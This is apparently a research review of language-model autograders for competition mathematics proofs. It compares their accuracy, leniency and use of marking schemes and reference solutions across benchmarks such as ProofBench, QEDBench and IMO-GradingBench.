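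*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more consistent preference when models ranked answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside models ranked it. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models seem to favour the kind of answer they would give, whether or not they know who wrote it. In proof grading, models could show a similar pattern without any favouritism if they fail to notice their own mistakes.

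An autograder can also favour models outside its own family. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares the quality of model-written proofs, reports trying three cheaper models as graders, including GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers rejected them because each was either too inaccurate or significantly biased towards certain models.

### Differences between fields

In QEDBench, how generously the models graded varied with the field of mathematics. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average grade was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous. They think that in complex analysis, experts accept proofs that skip routine steps, while the models mark them down.

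Part of this pattern could arise even if an autograder behaved identically in every field, because some fields had more flawed proofs than others. In combinatorics, experts passed only 27.3% of the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.1% of those by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so an autograder had many chances to be too generous. Most proofs in complex analysis were good, so nearly all its mistakes there had to be overly harsh grades.

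We can estimate the size of this effect by applying DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates to two hypothetical fields. In a field where experts pass 30% of proofs, DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly accept 27.7% of all proofs and wrongly reject 3.7%, so its pass rate would be 24 points too high. In a field where experts pass 95%, it would wrongly accept 2.0% and wrongly reject 11.7%, so its pass rate would be almost 10 points too low.

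Other evidence doesn't single out combinatorics either. Among the ProofBench solutions that Ma and colleagues inspected, grading errors, both too lenient and too harsh, were most common in algebra and geometry, at about a quarter each. False acceptance rates for each field would be a better test than average grades, because they don't depend on how many of the field's proofs deserve to pass.

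## Partial credit and unexpected solutions

Awarding partial credit is harder than passing or failing a proof, for people as well as models, because the grader must also estimate how much of a full solution is present and how serious each gap is. When Dekoninck and colleagues asked judges only whether proofs were correct, the judges marked fewer than 3% of them as uncertain. The ProofBench experts used the full scale from 0 to 7, and their scores fell into four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) and fully correct (7). When two experts differed by more than a point, Ma and colleagues required them to agree on the band. The researchers expected small initial differences for scores between 1 and 6, even with a marking scheme, because proofs in ordinary language can be ambiguous and graders weigh gaps differently.

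### The missing middle grades

Autograders tend to give middling work the highest or lowest grade. Zhang and colleagues counted how often ProofAutoGrader did this on IMO-GradingBench, and compared it with BetterGrader, the modified version their self-improving system produced. The table covers the solutions that experts placed in the two middle categories. Some entries, including the totals of 162 and 238, are calculated from the counts and percentages in the paper.

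| Experts' category | Autograder's category | ProofAutoGrader | BetterGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost (162 solutions) | Correct | 98 | 70 |
| | Almost | 13 | 43 |
| | Partial | 24 | 31 |
| | Incorrect | 27 | 18 |
| Partial (238 solutions) | Correct or almost | 54 | 60 |
| | Partial | 47 | 72 |
| | Incorrect | 137 | 106 |

ProofAutoGrader labelled at least 262 of these 400 solutions either fully correct or incorrect, and BetterGrader at least 194. They mostly gave full marks to nearly complete solutions and no marks to partial ones. Errors like these roughly preserve the solutions' ranking, so they lower the correlation with human grades less than a reader might expect from how many there are.

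Although BetterGrader improved on ProofAutoGrader in the middle of the scale, it recognised fewer of the fully correct solutions (85.7%, compared with 91.7%). The average error also barely changed, falling from 17.8% to 17.5% of the scale, partly because many of the corrections were small. Changing a 7 to a 6, for example, puts a solution in a different category but moves its grade by only one point.

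Some of the prompt changes explain why the model began giving middle grades again. Under the new instructions, a solution with any gap, even a minor one, can get at most 6. The model must check every item in the marking scheme before giving a 0, because an earlier version had often missed partial credit. It is also told to expect 30% to 40% of solutions to deserve a 7. About 30% do on IMO-GradingBench, so the hint suits this test set, but it could mislead the model on a hard competition where few solutions are correct.

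### Grades that the scale does not allow

Part of the problem is that these autograders can only give 0, 1, 6 or 7. If a human gives a solution 4, the nearest permitted grade is 6, but the rules in ProofAutoGrader's prompt lead to a 1 or a 0 if the proof of a major component is missing. An autograder could therefore find the same strengths and flaws as the human and still grade the solution 2 points too high or 3 or 4 points too low.

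Human graders often give grades that the scale doesn't include. On ProofBench, Grayzel counted 122 expert grades between 2 and 5, or 28% of the total. On IMO-GradingBench, humans gave 341 solutions a 6 or 7, of which about 300 were 7s and about 41 were 6s. If Zhang and colleagues kept the benchmark's own categories, those 41 were among the 162 "almost" solutions, and the other 121 or so had a human grade of 4 or 5.

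ProofAutoGrader labelled 51 of the "almost" solutions partial or incorrect, and the scale may account for many of those labels. It labelled another 98 fully correct. The scale can't account for these misjudgements, because a 6 was available and was closer to the human grade in every case.

Restricting graders to four grades has a fairly small effect when measured in points. On IMO-GradingBench, it causes an average error of only 0.27 points by itself, compared with a total of 1.3 points for the best model that Luong and colleagues tested. The effect is much larger near the pass mark, as the many near misses among Grayzel's false acceptances showed.

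But the available grades don't explain leniency in general. Gonzalez and colleagues also tried strict prompts that asked only for a pass or a fail, and the same autograders were still the lenient ones. Allowing every grade doesn't remove the errors either. Ma and colleagues' autograders could give any whole number from 0 to 7, and even the best one differed from the expert grade by more than a point on almost a quarter of solutions.

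### A false lemma in a nearly complete proof

Problem PB-Basic-027 in IMO-ProofBench shows how a solution can lose almost all its marks when it takes an unexpected route. In an acute triangle ABC, D and E are the feet of the altitudes from B and C respectively. Reflecting E in the lines AC and BC gives the points E₁ and E₂. The circle through C, E₁ and E₂ has centre O and meets AC again at X. The task is to prove that XO is perpendicular to DE.

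The candidate solution used an approach found in neither the reference solution nor the marking scheme. It reflected H, the point where the triangle's altitudes meet, in the same two lines to get H₁ and H₂. These points lie on the lines CE₁ and CE₂ and on the circle through A, B and C.

The solution then states a "key lemma" about circles that pass through C and meet the lines AC, CE₁ and CE₂ again at points X, P and Q. According to the lemma, every such circle makes the same angle with AC at X.

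The lemma is false. With C at the origin and AC along the horizontal axis, circles centred at (1, 0) and (1, 1) can both pass through C and meet AC again at (2, 0). The first crosses AC there at 90° and the second at 45°.

But the lemma is easy to repair by requiring the line PQ to always point in the same direction. All the circles are then scaled copies of each other, with C as the centre of scaling. Scaling preserves angles, so the claim becomes true.

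The extra condition also holds for the circle through C, E₁ and E₂ and the circle through A, B and C. Reflection preserves lengths, so CE₁ = CE₂ and CH₁ = CH₂. This makes E₁E₂ parallel to H₁H₂.

The human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7, because the rest of the proof was complete and the lemma follows immediately once the missing condition is added. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0, with the verdict that the solution depends entirely on a false lemma with an invalid proof and that the argument is "fundamentally flawed". The verdict is right about the lemma but doesn't account for how easily the lemma can be repaired.

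The prompt probably made the low grade more likely. If the model treats the lemma as a major component without a valid proof, it can't give a 6. A marking scheme written for another approach may also list nothing that earns a 1. Ospanov and colleagues reused this prompt in their "full" setting, so the same rules apply to some of their results.

Luong and colleagues see the case as evidence that ProofAutoGrader struggles to recognise progress in solutions the marking scheme did not anticipate. A single example can't establish this, because the false lemma might have earned a 0 in a conventional proof too. Luong and colleagues also say that such solutions are rare at olympiads, where the marking scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches. When an unexpected solution appears, the grader has to work out where its approach leads, and *RefGrader* (2025) points out that being able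 to solve the problem another way isn't enough.

### Why autograders take off too many points

On ProofBench, the best autograder gave at least 2 points too many to 10.8% of solutions and at least 2 points too few to 12.2%. These errors nearly cancelled, so its average bias was close to zero. Ma and colleagues also looked at why the autograder had been too harsh when they reviewed badly graded solutions.

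The autograder under-graded some solutions because it penalised mistakes they had already corrected. Language models often try an approach, abandon it and start again. Experts graded the final argument, while the autograder also counted the failed attempt, sometimes giving almost no points to a fully correct proof. In one case from the 2023 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations and a false claim, then restarted and reached a valid result.

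The autograder also sometimes penalised the same error twice. Suppose an error prevents a solution from earning 4 of the 7 points in the marking scheme. The solution should get 3 points, but if the autograder also deducts 3 for a "major error", the solution gets 0. Ma and colleagues found this pattern in the grading of DeepSeek-R1's solution to a problem from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the US and Canada. DeepSeek-R1 had analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression.

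A third cause was that the autograder demanded justification for trivial steps. On the first problem of the 2023 USAMO, o3 used a valid coordinate method but mislabelled one point, and the autograder then treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified. Geometry proofs are especially vulnerable because they are often long chains in which each step depends on the one before. An autograder may therefore reject the whole chain because it judged one step too harshly, or accept everything that follows an error it missed.

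Graders also make the opposite mistake and treat a fatal error as a minor gap, which is one of the causes of over-grading described earlier. For example, DeepSeek-R1's solution to a 2024 APMO problem claimed that a certain function is never negative. Counterexamples disprove the claim, and without it the solution's main reduction fails. The lemma in PB-Basic-027 was also false, but adding one condition fixes it. To tell the two cases apart, a grader has to ask how much of the argument would remain after a repair.

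The review doesn't show how often each cause occurred, because Ma and colleagues give no separate counts.

### How much a gap should cost

Some apparent under-grading is a disagreement about how much a proof may leave out. This may partly explain why some autograders were harsher than the QEDBench experts in complex analysis. The experts' criteria allowed proofs to omit steps that would be trivial to a specialist. Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of standard contour integrations, which are integrals along curves in the complex plane.

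The models that wrote the ProofBench solutions had a stricter prompt, with instructions to explain each step carefully and a warning that judges would assume the models could not explain anything they left out. An autograder that takes off points for an omitted routine step is arguably applying that rule. Ma and colleagues nevertheless count excessive demands for detail as under-grading, because their experts would have given more credit.

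Strict and lenient grading are both defensible. A strict grader can argue that the proof has to be on the page, because filling in gaps risks giving credit for reasoning the writer never did. A lenient grader can argue that qualified readers supply routine steps all the time, and that partial credit should reflect how much of the problem the writer solved.

Matching human grades seems to require both leniency and strictness. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), more liberal instructions on partial credit reduced the average error of every model tested. Under the stricter prompt, the models had been too harsh on students who had the right idea but used imperfect notation or left the final presentation incomplete. The paper warns that liberal instructions can also lead a model to infer reasoning that isn't in the answer. It recommends giving credit only when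 the model can identify the part of the answer that earns it.

The revisions that led to BetterGrader ended up with a similar mixture of leniency and strictness. One version gave 0 to a solution that proved 80% of a step listed in the marking scheme. A later version gave the point if the solution substantially achieved the step, even with minor gaps. That version was also stricter about full marks, with an instruction to give 6 whenever the choice between 6 and 7 was unclear. These rules were selected because they matched the grades in this benchmark, so they may not suit graders with other standards.

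How harshly to grade the solution to PB-Basic-027 depends on what the grade is for. Someone who plans to build on the proof has good reason to reject it as written, because it states a false lemma. If the grade is meant to measure progress, a 0 is much harder to defend, because adding one condition would make the proof complete.

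## What marking schemes contain and how much they help

A marking scheme settles many of these decisions in advance by fixing how many marks each step of a solution earns and how many each error loses. Ma and colleagues used a separate scheme for each problem in ProofBench and tested how much closer autograders came to the experts' grades when given the scheme.

### One scheme, item by item

The second problem of the 2025 USAMO concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P that has degree k and real coefficients has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

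The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction:

1. Keep only k + 1 of the roots. Every divisor of the smaller polynomial also divides P, so the condition still holds, and it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1.
2. Divide P by each of its n linear factors in turn. Each of the n quotients has a zero coefficient, but not in the first or last place. That leaves n − 2 places, so two quotients have a zero in the same place.
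3. Write these two quotients as (x + r₁)Q and (x + r₂)Q, where bₘ is the coefficient of xᵐ in Q. If both have a zero at xᵐ, then r₁bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0 and r₂bₘ + bₘ₋₁ = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ differ, bₘ and bₘ₋₁ are both zero.
4. Prove a lemma: a polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots. But all the roots of Q are real and distinct, which is a contradiction.

The marking scheme follows these steps:

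| Part | Item | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Reduction to n = k + 1, or a complete proof for k = 1 | 1 point |
| | Two quotients share a zero place | 2 points |
| | Q has two neighbouring zeros | 2 points |
| | Proof of the lemma, by Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs | 2 points, or 1 for a partial proof |
| Deductions | No justification for the reduction | At most 6 in total |
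| | Flawed lemma | At most 5 in total |
| | Solution stops after step 2 | At most 3 in total |
| | Minor gap, such as not using r₁ ≠ r₂ | −1 |
| No credit | Unjustified reduction, naming theorems, specific examples, noting that the roots are not zero | 0 |

The checkpoints add up to 7 points, and two of them can be met in more than one way. The caps mostly repeat limits that the checkpoints already set. For example, a solution without the lemma can earn at most 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 points, which is also the cap for a flawed lemma. That cap changes the score only if the grader has given a point for a partial proof of the lemma.

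Suppose a candidate solution carries out the first three steps but never mentions that r₁ and r₂ differ, then ends with "By Descartes' rule of signs, Q cannot have only real roots, a contradiction." The first three checkpoints earn 5 points. The lemma adds 0 because naming a theorem earns nothing, and the grader deducts 1 point for the minor gap in step 3, so the grade is 4.

A more generous grader might count the last sentence as a partial proof and start from 6. The cap for a flawed lemma and the deduction for the minor gap would then each remove one point. Under Ma and colleagues' rules for these schemes, only the largest deduction applies, so the grade is 5. Two graders can therefore follow the same scheme and differ by a point because they disagree about what counts as a partial proof.

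### How people write marking schemes

At the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), where volunteers grade the solutions, each problem has a "problem captain" who writes the marking scheme and settles difficult cases. According to USEMO, two or three graders read every solution and must agree on the score before it is final.

Chen advises captains to try the problem first, then read the official solutions and, if possible, some students' attempts. For each approach, they list the major milestones, weaker versions of those milestones, claims that students might guess without proof, and common errors in nearly complete solutions. They then test the list on randomly chosen papers. Chen suggests leaving the point values until last and discussing them with other graders, because all the problems in a contest should be graded about equally generously.

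Two of Chen's rules are meant to prevent solutions from collecting undeserved points. Captains should write a separate scheme for each type of approach, and a solution gets its highest total under any one scheme, with no adding of points across schemes. They should also give points for applying a theorem to the problem and drawing a conclusion from it, not for just mentioning it.

The ProofBench scheme above adds up the points for each part, which many competition schemes avoid. One of Chen's sample schemes, for a hard geometry problem from 2020, has items worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points, but a solution with all four gets 7. Under the ProofBench scheme, an attempt that stops after step 2 can earn 3 points, more than USEMO usually gives an unfinished solution.

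According to Chen, a marking scheme only has to give clear scores for normal papers. The captain personally decides the few strange cases so that they are graded consistently. An autograder must apply the scheme to unexpected solutions without a captain's ruling.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* adopted the rule about separate approaches. It grouped each problem's reference solutions by approach, produced one marking scheme per approach, and graded every candidate solution with the scheme for the approach it followed.

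### How a model drafted the schemes for ProofBench

Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the 145 marking schemes from each problem and its reference solutions, because writing them by hand would have been slow. Their prompt, based on Chen's guidance, requires each scheme to list checkpoints, work that earns no points, and deductions. At least 4 of the 7 points must go to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work. Slips in notation or arithmetic lose no points unless they invalidate the argument.

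Two experts chose the model and prompt by scoring draft marking schemes from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (as good as an expert's). On 18 problems, they preferred Gemini's drafts to o3's. On another 36, they slightly preferred drafts made without sample USEMO schemes in the prompt to drafts made with them. In this second round, both experts gave 35 of 36 drafts a 2 or a 3.

A scheme scored 2 if it was mostly correct but could be improved in its details, so this doesn't show that the model writes schemes as well as people do. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset to be reasonable and of high quality. The schemes for the remaining problems, roughly 22 with three graded solutions each, had some weakness.

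The experts' most serious complaint about the drafts was that many gave partial credit for just stating a lemma or formula, which Chen's rule about applying theorems is meant to prevent. Drafts also tended to give points for steps of the official solution, even where weaker results deserved credit. For one USEMO problem that asked for a bound, the official scheme based partial credit on how strong a bound the student proved, while the model's draft based it on steps of the official solution.

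The model had also never seen any attempts at the problem, while a captain can test a scheme on real papers before using it. Clarifying the wording of a scheme's criteria without using human grades may not make up for this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that doing so made model graders agree more with each other, but not more with people.

### The experiment with four contexts

ProofBench has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025: 36 from the Putnam Competition, 24 each from the IMO and the USAMO, 23 from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, 20 from the Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad, and 18 from the tests that select the US team for the IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution to every problem. The experts gave these 435 solutions a mean grade of 2.38 and a median of 1, so most were weak.

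Ma and colleagues had six models grade all 435 solutions under four conditions. Besides the problem and the candidate solution, the autograder received nothing, a reference solution, a marking scheme, or both. The table shows the mean absolute error in points out of 7:

| Autograder | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
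| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every model was most accurate when it had a marking scheme, with or without a reference solution. With both, o3 graded 76.5% of solutions within one point of the expert's grade, compared with 49.5% with neither. The scheme alone more than halved DeepSeek-R1's error, while the reference solution alone made almost no difference.

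Without a marking scheme, some models graded less accurately than a program that gives every solution 1 point without reading it. The experts' median grade was 1, so fewer than half of the solutions had a 0. Together with the mean grade of 2.38, this implies that the program's error would be at most 2.4. DeepSeek-R1's error was larger than that both with the reference solution alone and with neither a scheme nor a reference solution. GPT-4o's error was larger only when it had neither.

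The scheme improved the ranking of the grades as well as their level. When the models received the scheme alone, Kendall's τ rose from 0.10 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.32 to 0.49 for Gemini.

The experiment probably makes marking schemes look more useful than they would be elsewhere. The experts had graded with the same schemes, and o3's error rose when it used different ones. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgement before deciding on a grade, which may have brought their grades closer to a model's.

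Memorised solutions could have the opposite effect. Between 63% and 80% of the problems are older than the training cutoffs of o3, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. If these models partly remembered the official solutions, they had some help even when given no extra material. On new problems, they might grade less accurately without a scheme than the table suggests.

### Why a scheme reduces over-grading

Without extra material, all six models graded too high, by an average of 0.9 points (o3) to 2.6 points (GPT-4o). With the marking scheme alone, the bias ranged from −0.4 for o3 to +1.0 for GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues propose that an autograder without a scheme or a reference solution cannot measure how much progress a proof makes towards a full solution.

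o3 gave a higher grade without the two documents than with them in more than 60% of cases. The weaker the proof, the more the documents lowered its grade, and the correlation between proof quality and the change was 0.70. On problems where o3's own solution had scored 2 or less, it over-graded by 1.4 points on average without the documents. On problems where its solution had scored 5 or more, it gave 0.9 points more with the documents than without them.

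These patterns fit the explanation but don't prove it. A grader that gave every proof 3 points would also over-grade weak proofs and under-grade strong ones, so a correlation like this appears whenever grades are too close to the middle of the scale, whatever the cause. The result about problems that o3 cannot solve is not independent evidence, because solutions to harder problems are usually weaker.

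The experts had given a 0 to most of the proofs in the separate set by two weaker models. On this set, the two documents cut o3's error from 1.76 to 0.49 and DeepSeek-R1's from 3.65 to 0.75. Both improvements were larger than on the main set, which adds some support to the idea that the documents mainly stop autograders from over-grading weak work.

DeepSeek-R1 mainly lacked information about how much each step was worth. If it had graded badly only because it did not know how to solve the problems, the reference solution should have helped a great deal, but it barely helped.

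The prompts may account for part of this. When Ma and colleagues gave no marking scheme, they supplied a general scale on which an invalid proof with "some correct reasoning or key ideas" deserves 3 or 4 points. Olympiad graders would usually give such a proof no more than 2. An autograder that followed the scale would therefore over-grade many weak proofs, even if it judged their progress perfectly.

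In other cases, o3 missed an error when it graded without the documents. It called a proof for one Putnam problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With the documents, it identified that a key inequality fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 cases where the two grades were furthest apart, and 80% were proofs with sophisticated presentation and a fundamental logical error. So the documents help o3 find errors as well as decide how many points each step is worth.

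### Whether the model matters more than the context

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a much larger effect than the context, which in turn has a much larger effect than the instructions. Their table only partly supports the first claim.

The choice of model and the choice of context affected the error by similar amounts. For a given model, going from no extra material to the best of the other three contexts lowered the error by 0.68 to 1.54 points. In a given context, going from the worst model to the best lowered it by 0.81 to 1.41 points. The model accounts for about 46% of the variation among the 24 errors and the context for about 43%, with the rest due to particular combinations of the two.

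Much of the model's share comes from GPT-4o, the only one of the six that does not reason at length before it answers. With the marking scheme alone, the errors of the other five range from 1.02 to 1.30, a spread of 0.28 points, while better context reduced each one's error by at least 0.68 points. DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was more accurate than o3 without one.

The claim that the model matters more than the context is more convincing for weak models, because a marking scheme did not make them good graders. GPT-4o with the scheme was still slightly less accurate than o3 without any context. Ma and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, whose error was about 3.2 points whether it had the scheme, the reference solution or both. Including models like this one widens the gap between the best and worst graders, so whether the model or the context appears to matter more depends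 on which models are compared. Among capable reasoning models, the context mattered more.

### Flexible and strict instructions

Ma and colleagues compared three sets of instructions for how closely an autograder should follow a marking scheme. The flexible version tells the autograder to put the validity of the argument first and treat the scheme as advice. If a solution uses another valid method, the autograder matches the solution's steps to checkpoints that play the same role. The strict version requires the autograder to follow the scheme, and the basic version gives little guidance.

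The comparison also helps to explain an odd result in the main table. Adding a reference solution to the scheme helped only o3 and made the other five models less accurate. But the instructions changed at the same time. With the scheme alone, the prompt required autograders to follow it exactly, while with both documents it was the flexible version. The next table separates the two changes, with bias in brackets after each error:

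| Autograder | Both documents, flexible | Both documents, strict | Scheme only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.07 (−0.38) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.14 (+0.15) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.23 (+0.31) |

The last two columns are similar for all three models, with slightly better results for the scheme alone. Adding a reference solution did not make an autograder more accurate when it already had a marking scheme and strict instructions. The apparent gain for o3 from having both documents disappears under strict instructions, so it was probably due to the flexible wording.

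Flexible instructions worked best for o3, and strict ones worked best for Gemini and o4-mini. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance to avoid giving too much credit. A simpler explanation is that strict instructions lowered every model's grades by about the same amount, 0.30 to 0.37 points. That helped Gemini and o4-mini, which were over-grading, and hurt o3, which had almost no bias to begin with.

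The ranking figures fit this simpler explanation. Under strict instructions, Kendall's τ fell for all three models, from 0.50 to 0.46 for o3, from 0.53 to 0.48 for Gemini and from 0.48 to 0.44 for o4-mini. Gemini and o4-mini gave scores closer to the experts' but were no better at telling which of two solutions deserved more points. Someone who only needs a ranking might prefer the flexible instructions for all three models.

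A much larger study of university exams found the same dependence on a grader's initial bias. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) had language models grade students' programming work in computer vision and machine learning. A short passage added to the prompt included the instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". On the computer vision exam, this raised the errors of 14 of 17 open-weight models to at least 8 points out of 35, whereas two human graders differed by 2.6 points on average. Three of the models gave almost every student 0.

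On the machine learning exam, however, the same passage made seven of the 17 models more accurate. Most of the models had been over-grading that exam, and the passage offset some of this. The more a model over-graded under the neutral prompt, the more the strict passage tended to help it (r = −0.73 between its initial bias and the change in its error). Strict wording can therefore seem to improve grading on one exam and make grades much less accurate on another, so it makes sense to measure an autograder's bias on some human-graded work before choosing the instructions.

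Later proof graders mix the two styles. The prompts in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the newer version of MathArena, and *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, say that the grader "must follow" the marking scheme, but they also call the scheme advisory and allow other methods. Neither instruction clearly takes priority, so an autograder could reasonably treat the scheme as binding or as advisory.

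### Newer graders

The most direct check with newer models comes from Ospanov and colleagues. They tested 11 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, on their 48 flawed proofs. Each of these 14 graders worked once with a marking scheme and reference solution and once with neither. The error was lower with the documents for nine graders and higher for five. The table shows six of the 14, with averages over repeated runs:

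| Autograder | Error, neither | Error, both | Bias, neither | Bias, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.15 | 1.38 | −1.41 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.06 | 1.62 | +1.57 | +1.37 |
| GPT-5 | 1.66 | 1.51 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.65 | 1.62 | −0.61 | +1.18 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.88 | 2.23 | −1.00 | +1.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.70 | 2.28 | −0.15 | +1.90 |

Both studies tested GPT-5 as a grader. The two documents lowered its error by 0.65 points on ProofBench but by only 0.16 here. They also lowered its grades on ProofBench, reducing over-grading from 1.03 points to 0.30, but raised them here, turning under-grading into over-grading. Here, the documents raised the average grades of 13 of the 14 graders, all except Gemini 3 Pro.

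This is probably because these proofs are correct solutions with inserted errors, so nearly every step in the marking scheme appears in some form. Ospanov and colleagues report that smaller models awarded most of the points on each line of the scheme and sometimes invented content instead of following the reference solution. In ProofBench, weak solutions often lacked the required steps altogether, so checking for them lowered the grade.

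This is only a partial replication, since it covers six problems and uses different prompts. But it shows that a marking scheme helps less when the flaws are hidden inside the expected steps. It also supports the view that the model matters. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had both documents, switching on extended reasoning cut its error from 2.29 to 1.36. The documents themselves reduced the error by less, 0.72 without reasoning and 0.34 with it.

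Results from other subjects also vary. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), a structured marking scheme brought every model tested closer to human grades on 1,200 exam answers. On the computer vision exam, Habibullah and colleagues found that Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, depended more on the reference solution than on the item-by-item breakdown of points. Removing the solution raised the error by about 0.8 points out of 35 and turned under-grading into over-grading. Removing the breakdown changed the error by at most 0.12 points, but the model still had the question's main marking criteria. For one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removing the reference solution cut the error on that exam by 3.1 points, from 7.5, but hardly changed it on the machine learning exam.

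## Where grading guidelines fall short

A marking scheme usually brings an autograder's grades closer to the experts', but even a detailed scheme does not guarantee that the autograder is trustworthy. Autograders follow the scheme only partly, the scheme captures only some of what experts reward, and closer agreement with experts does not always mean better judgement.

### Whether autograders follow the scheme

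QEDBench has two marking schemes for every problem. The expert version lets a proof use standard graduate-level theorems. The course-specific version imitates an undergraduate course and penalises proofs that use advanced results, such as the residue theorem, without deriving them. Gonzalez and colleagues had the autograders use both. GPT-5.2 Pro's grades correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the expert version and 0.67 under the course-specific one, with average errors of 0.13 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the correlation also fell by only 0.01 or 0.02.

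Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity". They conclude that a model's existing standard for a good proof overrides its instructions, and that better grading will have to come from training rather than more detailed prompts.

The comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. No autograder graded without a scheme, so we can't tell from the results how much either version of the scheme helped. The human experts used only the expert version, so an autograder that followed the course-specific version would mark down some proofs the experts had accepted, and its correlation with their grades would fall slightly, as it did. A better test would compare each autograder's grades under the two versions.

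The two versions also overlap heavily. One problem requires a path through a graph in which every set of half the vertices has many neighbours. Both versions give full marks for the same argument, which shows by induction that at least half of the graph is reachable at each step and then traces a path back from the end. Both give 0.9 to a solution that leaves out the tracing back and 0.25 to one that relies on an advanced theorem without justification. An autograder that followed the guidelines exactly would give most solutions to this problem the same grade under either version.

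The autograders' verdicts did become somewhat stricter under the course-specific version:

| Autograder | False acceptance rate, expert version | False acceptance rate, course version | False rejection rate, expert version | False rejection rate, course version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | 34.4% | 9% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 35.1% | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | 72.1% | 2% | 3.4% |

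For GPT-5.2 Pro, the two changes nearly cancelled each other out, and its verdicts matched the experts' about 82% of the time under both versions. This small response may be appropriate, since the instructions differ so little.

Individual grades give better evidence that autograders don't always follow the rules they are given. The scale behind the QEDBench schemes reserves 0 for proofs that are completely wrong or missing, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave partial credit to the error messages that appeared in place of solutions.

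Instructions can also have too much effect. The strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent problem in that step.

### Schemes that make grading worse

On the 48 proofs with planted errors, four of the 14 graders that Ospanov and colleagues tested had a higher weighted kappa without a reference solution and marking scheme:

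| Autograder | Weighted kappa, neither | Weighted kappa, both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The difference for GPT-5 mini is smaller than the usual variation between its own runs, but the one for Qwen3.5-27B is much larger.

One geometry proof shows how a scheme can mislead. The human grade was 2. Without the two documents, Kimi K2.5 gave the proof an average of 1.94 over 16 gradings. It identified that the solution calls two parallel lines perpendicular and wrongly treats a four-sided figure as a rectangle. With the documents, it gave the proof 7 all 16 times. One item in the scheme rewards a proof that a point M is the centre of a certain circle. Kimi K2.5 awarded that item because the solution claims to prove this, although when grading without the scheme it had found the steps behind the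 claim missing or false.

Ospanov and colleagues offer three explanations for why a model may give too much credit when it grades with a marking scheme. The scheme splits grading into separate items, so an error in the first step may no longer reduce the credit for a later step that depends on it. Each item describes part of a correct proof, so a solution that applies the right theorem wrongly still matches the wording. And when a prompt asks how many of 3 points a solution earned, a weak model tends to deduct a little from 3 instead of giving 0.

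One of the paper's own examples suggests that larger models also have this problem, despite the paper's claim that they don't. In a problem about dividing cupcakes, a solution applies Hall's theorem, a result about matching, to the wrong graph. Gemini 3 Pro took off points for the graph but gave full credit for the two later items that depend on it. Its grades averaged 5.25, while the human grade was 0. Kimi K2.5 is also very large, so size alone doesn't prevent this mistake.

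Grading guidelines are less useful when flaws are hidden inside the expected steps, as GPT-5's results on the two test sets suggested. With extended reasoning switched off in the small model Qwen3.5-9B, the guidelines raised its root mean square error on proofs with planted errors from 2.52 points to 4.00. On ProofBench, they reduced the same model's error from 3.16 to 2.29 and raised its weighted kappa from 0.47 to 0.70.

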